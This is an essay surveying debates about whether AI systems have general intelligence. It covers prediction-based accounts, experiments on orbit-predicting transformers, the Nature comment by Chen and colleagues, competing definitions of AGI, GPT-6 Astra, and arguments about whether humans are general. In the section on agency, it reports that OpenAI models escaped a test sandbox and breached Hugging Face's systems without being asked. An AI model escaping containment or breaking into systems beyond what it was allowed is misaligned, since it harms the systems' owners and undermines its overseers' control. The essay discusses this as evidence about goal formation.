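Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, starts from what living things and machines have in common. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that prediction is the basis of intelligence in both. Take a bacterium looking for food. It compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago, and if things are improving it tends to keep swimming the same way. In effect it predicts that there is more sugar ahead. Brains make richer predictions over longer periods, including predictions of what other animals will do and of what will follow from their own actions. (Agüera y Arcas also thinks that larger intelligences form when smaller ones cooperate.)

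A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and many kinds of knowledge and skill can help with that. To continue "The ice was thin, so when the skater reached the middle", it helps to have some representation of ice, weight and cold water. To continue a page of arithmetic, it helps to be able to add. Agüera y Arcas therefore sees no deep difference between predicting well enough across all these subjects and understanding them. He takes a functional view, in which what a system does matters more than what it is made of, so he gives little weight to Searle's further question of whether the system *really* understands.

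Agüera y Arcas's account of intelligence as prediction explains why training on text produced so many abilities that nobody programmed, which Searle's and Bender's arguments leave largely unexplained. It does not easily explain what the predictions are for. A tide table predicts the sea accurately but does nothing with its predictions, which is partly why Agüera y Arcas includes influencing one's own future in intelligence. A bacterium that predicts badly may starve. When a language model predicts badly in training, an algorithm adjusts its parameters, which does not resemble starving. Someone who thinks intelligence needs an organism will say this difference is decisive, while Agüera y Arcas can reply that an agent acting on its predictions is enough.

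### Planets, ellipses and forces

Experiments can test one part of the dispute, whether a network that predicts well has learned how the thing it predicts works. Planetary motion makes a good test because astronomers could predict it accurately before they could explain it. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary positions very accurately from the rule that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses and weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to problems unrelated to orbits.

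In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that it would need only a few examples if it had already learned Newton's law. Its force predictions were poor. When they used a program to search for the formula that best matched those predictions, the results were nonsense, such as a force proportional to the cosine of a cosine of one mass, and the formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems. The task was feasible, because a simpler method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law.

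A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network may have had no way to learn the masses from the orbits. In the test of the formula, Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true forces from each test orbit in the extra training, so the network only had to account for the distance. They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where networks learned little more about the board than they needed to choose legal moves. Networks that nearly always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one.

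This supports Block on a point his imaginary machine left open, because a real system produces excellent behaviour by a process quite unlike the one we would have assumed. But Vafa and colleagues discovered this by giving the network a new task and observing its behaviour. Someone who judges intelligence by behaviour can therefore take the result as a reason for broader tests, of the sort Chollet wanted, and need not look inside the network.

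Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, did look inside the networks. They traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. It never fully learned how the bins were arranged, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law about distance. Liu and colleagues gave their own small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise in training to keep small errors from building up. They then tested whether a simple linear formula could recover physical quantities from the networks' internal activity.

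The result depended on how many past positions the network was given. With 100, the size and shape of the ellipse were readable almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the force was readable almost perfectly (about 0.999), and the ellipse less well. The shorter history favours Newton's account because two positions show how far the planet just moved. Without any force it would move the same distance again in a straight line, so the network mainly has to calculate how much the sun's pull bends the path.

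These results support Agüera y Arcas, since training only on prediction produced compact internal descriptions of orbits that nobody had labelled for the network. They also make it hard to describe such networks as lookup tables. But the long-view network, which represented orbits as ellipses, predicted better than the one that represented forces, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction did not by itself produce a Newtonian model, and the researchers obtained one by restricting the network's input. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of the world.

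Reading a quantity off a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it, and Liu and colleagues had to know what to look for. A stronger test would combine the two methods by giving the two-position network a new problem about forces and seeing whether it learned faster than the other network. Both teams also used networks that are tiny by current standards and were trained only on orbits or board games, so neither result shows how much a large language model has inferred about the world.

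No result of this kind will persuade Searle or Crane, because a man with a rulebook and enough time could calculate ellipses or forces by hand without knowing that the numbers have anything to do with planets.

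## Do current AI systems have general intelligence?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues), a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that large language models have general intelligence by any standard we would apply fairly to a person. (The lead author, Eddy Keming Chen, is the philosopher with the example of the slow chess master.) In September, OpenAI's president made a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra. Critics mostly accept that the systems do well on tests but deny that general intelligence follows from this. Some add that the people announcing AGI have quietly changed what the term means.

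### The case for yes

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test for it and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Some cases are clear without a threshold. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums, because it lacks breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. A system also needs depth, which Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes as strong performance in those areas rather than merely superficial engagement.

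They then drop requirements that no individual person meets. Nobody knows everything even in their own field, and nobody can do every cognitive task. A generally intelligent system needn't work like a brain either, and it needn't surpass us, since that would be superintelligence. What remains is a matter of evidence, which they sort into three increasingly demanding tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
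- Expert level: gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

According to Chen and colleagues, the best language models have reached the first two. Hardly any people reach the third, so it can't be a requirement for general intelligence.

The last step is an appeal to consistency. We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than an olympiad medal. If general intelligence is the best explanation of a person's record, it should also be the best explanation of a similar record in a machine.

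This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a machine never make mistakes. But we accept weak evidence of general intelligence in people partly because we already know so much about them. Human abilities tend to come together, so a teenager who wins a medal in mathematics can almost certainly also remember what you told her this morning. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. When abilities are this uneven, far above human level in some areas and below it in others, success on one task is much weaker evidence of success on another, so a machine has to pass many more tests before we can fairly draw the same conclusion.

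### Does it matter how the system was made?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin also makes a better objection, which doesn't depend on the lookup-table argument from the previous section. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including how the thing we are judging came about. In a grocery store, we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing fake apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin thinks we are in that position with language models, so holding them to a higher standard than people is not a bias.

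Suppose a stranger working without help and an AI system trained on most published case law each answer a hard legal question well. To use invented numbers, say that without a general grasp of the law, the stranger would have a 1 in 100 chance of answering well, perhaps because she happened to have read about the case, and the system would have a 1 in 3 chance. Assume also that anyone with a general grasp would certainly answer well, and that we start with even odds that each has one. The answer should then make us 99% sure that the stranger has a general grasp of the law, but only 75% sure that the system does.

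Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a reason to take the one in three seriously in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. As more money has come to depend on benchmark scores, companies have increasingly trained models on the benchmarks themselves or on synthetic data that closely resembles them.

Maudlin is right about the evidence, but his argument also shows how a machine could meet the higher standard. If the legal question is unlike anything in the training data, a lucky answer is less likely, and the system's success counts for nearly as much as the stranger's. Maudlin doesn't accept this, and when another reader asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, he said no. That answer goes beyond weighing evidence. He does think the inference would be more plausible for a silicon-based alien,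 because it would presumably have evolved rather than been built by a large team of engineers. But unlike the programmers of Block's table, the engineers behind a language model didn't write its answers. They set up a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions improve, and in that respect the model is more like the alien than the table.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also a reply in *Nature*, goes further. He argues that we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know that language models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction (tokens are words or pieces of words). In his view, this mechanism sufficiently explains what the models do, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

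No machine could pass that test, since a machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. People might fail it too. If neuroscientists worked out how neurons produce a geometry proof, nobody would conclude that geometers had never been intelligent. "Token prediction" also describes the task engineers trained the network to do, and reveals little about how the network does it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that people in the field do not understand why it succeeded.

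Some critics also call language models "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training text. Several commenters on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) say more precisely that the models can interpolate between examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter, who has reviewed research on how these networks work internally, replies that the distinction hardly applies to data with very many dimensions.

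If you pick 100 numbers at random and then one more in the same way, the chance that the new number lies outside the range of the others is only 2 in 101. But if each example is described by 1,000 independent numbers, a new example can lie between the old ones only if all 1,000 of its numbers fall within the ranges already seen, and the chance of that is (99/101)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million. In this sense almost every new input requires extrapolation. Text isn't a list of independent numbers, so there may be a better way to define interpolation. Without one, we can't use the claim that models "only interpolate" to predict which tasks they will fail.

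### Agency, world models and hallucination

Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't set their own goals, and that even AI agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. In their example, the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent if it had really answered every question correctly, even if it never acted without being asked. Will Conner believes they dismiss autonomy far too quickly, because he thinks *general* intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in a new situation and adapting to pursue them.

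The two sides may be closer than they sound, since forming goals comes in degrees. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and breached the systems of the model repository Hugging Face (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Nobody had asked for a break-in, so the models had evidently adopted a goal of their own, although they were still working within a test that people had started. Current agents meet the condition for general intelligence if it only requires choosing means and intermediate goals, which they sometimes do in alarming ways, but not if it requires wanting something before anyone has asked.

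On world models, Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. This bar is deliberately low, but it makes the claim testable. The orbit experiments described earlier suggest that systems will often meet it only partly, since a network that predicted positions well could still get forces badly wrong. Ali Hasan, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that this definition also conflicts with Searle's argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address.

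Chen and colleagues give their shortest answer to the objection that models hallucinate, or present false information as fact. They say hallucination is becoming less common and that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. This is true, but people often know where their knowledge runs out. One commenter observes that a philosophy professor could tell you roughly which of her answers to distrust, and that we could check her estimate against her actual errors. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or gave no firm verdict, while the models tended to answer confidently. The study dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Knowing how much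 one knows does seem to be part of general intelligence, and pointing out that people are fallible too doesn't show that the models have this ability.

### Did AGI arrive in 2023?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made the claim much earlier, in a 2023 essay which said that AGI had arrived because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that this reasoning treats how general a system is as separate from how good it is. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

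Musser notes that a person with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. The bigger difficulty is that the two dimensions can't be wholly independent, because we have to decide how well a system must do tasks before we can count the ones it can do. For example, few people would say that a model can play chess if it answers a chess question with an illegal move.

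In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and thought people might later date its arrival to this model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that the launch materials don't formally claim AGI. Days earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term.

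Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Only the missing spark counts against human-level intelligence, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do, but faster, would be well above the average person. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on so much of the internet. It would be more compact than us, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. That may be a fine goal for research, but it describes something better than any human.

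The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do, and calls for better ways to measure machine cognition. Chen and colleagues could agree with both points, because they don't require a system to think like a human. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the comparison with minds altogether. She, Henry Farrell and two co-authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are a cultural technology, like print or libraries, that lets people use what others have found out. That describes a chatbot explaining photosynthesis well, but it fits less well when Astra works out the rules of a game that ARC Prize has never published, because those rules aren't in any library.

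### Percentiles and pay

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the same two dimensions as Agüera y Arcas. It separates narrow systems from general ones and grades both by performance. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and said that no system had yet reached Competent AGI.

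The levels treat general intelligence as a matter of degree, which suits a property with no sharp boundary. But a Competent system only has to match the median skilled adult on *most* tasks, and may be much worse on the rest. A system that was excellent at nearly everything but remembered nothing could therefore qualify, unless memory counts as part of learning new skills. Someone also still has to choose the tasks and find enough skilled adults to do them.

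OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by an economic standard, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into breadth across different kinds of work and autonomy, which means working without someone directing each step. Astra's launch figures show clearer improvement in autonomy than in breadth. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps, Astra scored 41.4%. These figures don't show that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, much of which is physical, such as nursing and plumbing.

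A deeper problem with the Charter's definition is that the work counted as valuable changes as machines take it over. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and farm machinery now outperforms them at most of what they did, but that machinery is not AGI. People moved to work that machines couldn't do. If that happens again, AI systems could keep improving without meeting the definition. Measuring AI by the share of today's work it can do better than people would avoid this problem, but the Charter doesn't specify a date.

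Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They find such modest figures hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The figures are evidence against the claim that AI already does most economically valuable work, but they are weak evidence of what AI is able to do, because firms can leave a capable system unused while they work out whom to trust with it.

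OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a different definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This leaves out the requirements for work and autonomy, so Delphi's oracle would meet this definition but not the company's other one. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer statement of principles puts less emphasis on AGI.

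### Where current systems fall short

A released model's network usually stays fixed, so a user's correction lasts only for the conversation unless software saves it. This is partly a design choice and partly a current shortcoming. A company could keep training a model on its users' conversations, but some users would feed it nonsense, new training can damage old skills, and earlier safety tests would not cover the updated model. Also, no one has a reliable way to make a large network learn a lasting skill from a few examples, as an apprentice does.

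How serious the gap is depends on what we count as the system. A contributor to Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, since no natural boundary separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or your conversation from someone else's. If the system is a single conversation, it learns for a few hours and then ends. If it is a released model, it has stopped learning. If it is a company's series of models, it learns something every few months, mostly through what the company's engineers learn. The gap is an objection in principle only if, as Wang holds, adaptation *is* intelligence, and even then it applies more to the released model than to the series.

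Current systems fall short more clearly in their reliability over long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. Most jobs require a higher success rate than 50%. If the risk of a mistake that ruins the task were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Real errors aren't spread so evenly, but the pattern explains how a system can be impressive in a demonstration and still need supervision.

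People also fail at long projects, but they often notice in time to ask for help. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, from October 2026, reports that outside evaluators think inflated laboratory scores and opaque testing hide how reliable Astra is. Independent researchers also told the outlet that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That seems wrong for ARC-AGI-3, because the harness used for the 99.9% score preserved the model's own reasoning and gave it no hints about the games. The complaint about opaque testing is harder to dismiss.

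Open-ended research is harder to assess. Early in 2026 a paper on AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, quoted by a contributor to Leiter Reports, cautioned that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. That caution is already out of date for mathematics, since Astra has helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. But a proof is either right or wrong, and other research has no such check. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and stronger models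 have appeared since. The results do count against calling the systems autonomous researchers, but they don't show a lack of general intelligence by ordinary standards, since most people couldn't do the engineering either.

The choice of definition matters most for physical skill. A language model without a robot can't change a bandage, but Chen and colleagues don't count this against it, because they consider the demand for a body anthropocentric. Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling, since they define general intelligence by what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, but they would then need a reason for excluding it other than that current systems lack it. Under the Charter's definition, the lack of physical skill is a shortcoming like any other, which better robots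 could remove.

Social competence is less clear-cut. Models can hold a conversation well enough to pass for human, but the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says they decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from written decisions, whereas judges often decide for reasons they never write down. If he is right, this is a limit of the data. Human beginners don't find those reasons in the opinions either, but learn them by watching what judges do. A model trained on outcomes as well as opinions might learn some of them too.

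### Are people talking about the same thing?

"AGI" may not refer to a single property, because people who use the term agree neither on a definition nor on which systems qualify. *Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of abilities. On that view, AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another.

People disagree about which changes would bring a system closer to AGI, as well as about where the threshold is. "Tall" has no exact threshold either, but everyone agrees that growing makes a person taller. Better robot hands would bring a system closer to AGI under the Charter's definition but not under Chen and colleagues'. A lasting memory would raise its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but wouldn't matter to Agüera y Arcas, who thinks we had AGI in 2023. He and a labour economist who says AGI isn't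 here can both be right, because they may mean different things by the term.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that the term once clearly meant flexible competence in new situations, and that people with commercial motives weakened that meaning. But early uses of the term differed. Gubrud's original standard was already close to the economic one, while the book that made the phrase known stressed learning.

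The term "AGI" still has meaning, because practically everyone agrees that a pocket calculator isn't AGI and that a machine able to do everything any person can do would be. But every current system falls between those two, where the definitions conflict. The table applies five of these definitions to GPT-6 Astra.

| Definition | What it requires | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | What decides the verdict |
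|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, including ones nobody trained for | Yes, and so were its predecessors in 2023 | Range counts, and the level can be low |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Yes | Expert results count; memory, a body and goals of its own are optional |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | At least the median of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Unsettled | No one has published a comparison with skilled adults across enough tasks |
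| Hendrycks and colleagues | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in ten domains | Probably not, though they list no score for it | Lasting memory is required, and it is disputed whether saved notes count |
| OpenAI's Charter | High autonomy, and better results than humans at most economically valuable work | No | Long tasks still need supervision, and much valuable work is physical |

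## Are humans general, and could another mind surpass them in kind?

Most definitions of AGI take human beings as the model of generality. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "we think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and that brains are "extremely general", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. If Hassabis is right, a greater mind might only do faster what we can already do, whereas LeCun's view implies that we may lack whole kinds of thinking without noticing.

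### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues developed the argument in February 2026, in the paper that proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They write that people call human intelligence general either because an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things or because humans can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, since the list of things that count comes from what humans do. Evolution equipped us to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess has proved much easier than walking for machines.

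Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player of all time. He is superb for a human, but it is fairly easy to write a program that plays far better, so they conclude that he isn't objectively good at chess. LeCun blames the brain's architecture, which lacks the speed and memory to track the huge tree of possible moves involved in looking far ahead. Hassabis thinks this overlooks the more impressive feat, which is that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

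A task that people can't learn even with all the information in front of them would be a better example of a blind spot than Carlsen, who knows what he is losing at and can study why. If we scramble the pixels of thousands of cat and dog photographs, rearranging every photograph in the same way, a simple neural network that treats the pixels as an unordered list learns to tell the animals apart as well as it does with the originals. A person would see static, probably even after years of practice, because our visual system treats neighbouring points as related and we can't turn that off.

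Other gaps in human ability are smaller than they look. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something that animals do and humans can't do at a high level. But some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues, and in 2021 Liam Norman and colleagues reported teaching the skill to blind and sighted volunteers in ten weeks. The volunteers were still far worse at it than bats, but they had learned something that evolution hardly prepared them for.

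### What Turing's universal machine gives a mind

Hassabis accuses LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but claims that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains qualify because they are approximate Turing machines.

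In 1936, Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that moves along a tape, reading one symbol at a time and writing another according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that a single Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could do the same, so no ordinary computer, however advanced, can compute anything that such a person could not.

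Nobody has unlimited paper or time, and a person can follow every step of a procedure without understanding what it is about, as with Searle's rulebook. Someone could simulate a brilliant physicist's brain on paper without learning any physics.

Universality is also about running programs, while Hassabis's claim is about learning. A laptop with an empty disk is as universal as any other computer, but it can't play noughts and crosses until someone supplies a program. Learning requires a way of getting from experience to the right program, and Turing's proof doesn't provide one. People have such a method, but the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun is about the range of things it lets them learn.

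Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are roughly universal, their finite memory, time and attention confine them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. A rough count supports this. A rule that sorts things into two groups by 60 yes-or-no features can put each of about 10¹⁸ combinations of features in either group, so there are 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ possible rules. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections that store ten bits each would hold 10¹⁵ bits, enough to represent only a vanishing fraction of those rules.

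But with 100 features, the same would be true of all the world's computers combined. If generality means covering a noticeable share of all possible rules, then nothing physical is general, and the count gives no reason to single out humans as specialists. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless lists of yes-or-no answers that nobody would want to learn.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, all learners perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the idea in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier mornings.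 There are eight possible histories.

Suppose two learners, a repeater and an alternator, both guess T on the first morning. After that, the repeater expects the same outcome as the day before, and the alternator expects the opposite. They make the following numbers of mistakes.

| History | Repeater | Alternator |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
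| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Each of the 128 possible learners, including one that always guesses T, is perfect in one history, makes one mistake in three histories and two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every time in the last. Whatever happens on the first two mornings, two histories remain possible, one ending in T and the other in N. Counting all histories equally therefore amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, which would make learning impossible.

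Now suppose the cook makes oatmeal in batches, so the taste changes at most once in three days. That rules out only TNT and NTN, but the repeater now makes 7 mistakes in 18 guesses and the alternator makes 11. A mild regularity is enough to make one learner better than the other.

A similar condition applies to search problems, such as finding the highest point in a landscape. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when all landscapes in a class are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only if every rearrangement of a landscape's heights also belongs to the class. Real problems rarely meet this condition. For example, shuffling the heights of the Alps would produce a field of spikes unlike any real mountain range.

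Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't need equal weights. For any learner that relies only on data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well, so every such learner has a bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) rightly warns that we can't work out which method suits the real world just from the fact that it isn't uniform.

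One bias may be useful in many fields. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) converted tables of data on things like airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned to make useful predictions. The researchers attribute this to real data from very different fields having short descriptions, and to neural networks preferring simple patterns of any kind. This also weakens another of Goldfeder and colleagues' arguments, that a system which spreads finite energy over ever more tasks will have almost none left for each. That would follow if every task had to be learned from scratch, but someone who learns to read in order to study law can also read about medicine.

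A mind that expects regularity is a specialist only in comparison with minds suited to worlds where learning is hopeless, so the theorem gives LeCun's argument little support. That argument has to rest on patterns in our own world that people can't learn, like the scrambled photographs, and it is an open question how many of those matter.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hassabis, holding that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could. An explanation, for Deutsch, is an account of what exists and why it behaves as it does, such as Newton's theory of gravity as opposed to a table of planetary positions. People reach explanations by guessing, criticising the guesses and guessing again. Deutsch (2019) links this ability to our ancestors' imitation of complex behaviour, which required them to guess what an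 action was for. He argues that adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses isn't enough, because someone has to think of the new ones.

Deutsch believes this ability arrived all at once, as universality did in computers. A machine built only to add can't process words, however fast it runs. But once a machine can run any program, later machines improve on it only in speed and memory. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he applies this to the suggestion that aliens might understand things we can't, as we understand quantum theory and chimpanzees can't. He argues, in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He considers it an appeal to the supernatural to claim that no such aid could remove the barrier, because that puts part of the world beyond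 explanation.

He expects machines to be capable of general intelligence too. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School republished, he argues that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as we like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes this, arguing that mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system one would have to model. If so, engineers will never build a mind that surpasses ours, but one might still have evolved on another planet.

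Turing could prove that one computer can imitate all the others because he had an exact definition of what they do. Nobody has a comparable definition of an explanation, so nobody can prove that human guessing would eventually reach every explanation. One commenter under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that we can't wipe a brain and reload it, so something built into us, such as an innate structure for language, might limit us permanently.

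Differences between people are also a problem for Deutsch's theory. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel noted that more than a fifth of American adults in one literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch generally attributes such gaps to people's ideas and interests, except in cases of brain damage. That is possible, but if he can explain every failure this way, no failure counts against his theory.

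### Was language the last threshold?

A chimpanzee's brain has the same general plan as ours and roughly a third as many neurons. If tripling the number enabled us to understand quantum theory, perhaps tripling it again would enable a mind to understand something we can no more imagine than a chimpanzee can imagine an electron. To answer this argument, Deutsch has to say that the step from ape to human was a threshold that minds cross only once.

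There is some evidence of a threshold. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team taught a chimpanzee named Nim about 125 signs. Nim's longer strings of signs were mostly repetition, and Terrace concluded that Nim had not learned to form sentences. Human toddlers learn to form sentences with far less instruction.

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that natural intelligence can't rise above the human level anywhere in the universe. He builds on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted language as the last of eight major transitions in evolution. In Miles's account, shared concepts allowed groups to grow from about a hundred relatives to whole nations. Since culture now holds these groups together, he thinks natural selection no longer has anything to act on. He therefore expects aliens to have an average IQ of around 100.

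That figure means nothing for aliens, because an IQ score only ranks people against other people. The premise about selection is also doubtful. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread after people began keeping dairy animals, so culture can create new selection pressures. And if evolution did stop as soon as our ancestors crossed the threshold, we should expect to be close to the minimum intelligence needed for a civilisation. Bostrom draws this conclusion in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. Even if Miles's limit holds, it applies only to minds that evolve naturally.

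### Closed to us, open to others

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some truths are beyond us. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats can't, and we can grasp some things that monkeys can't, and he sees no reason for the series to end with us.

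McGinn's candidate for something humans can't explain is whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. We know consciousness through introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, and we know the brain through the senses, which show it only as an object in space. He argues that the concepts we need to explain such an object will always be further physical concepts, so neither introspection nor the senses can reveal how the brain and consciousness are linked. He insists that the link is natural and that a different sort of mind might find it simple. This answers Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism, because the fact that humans can't explain something doesn't imply that nothing could.

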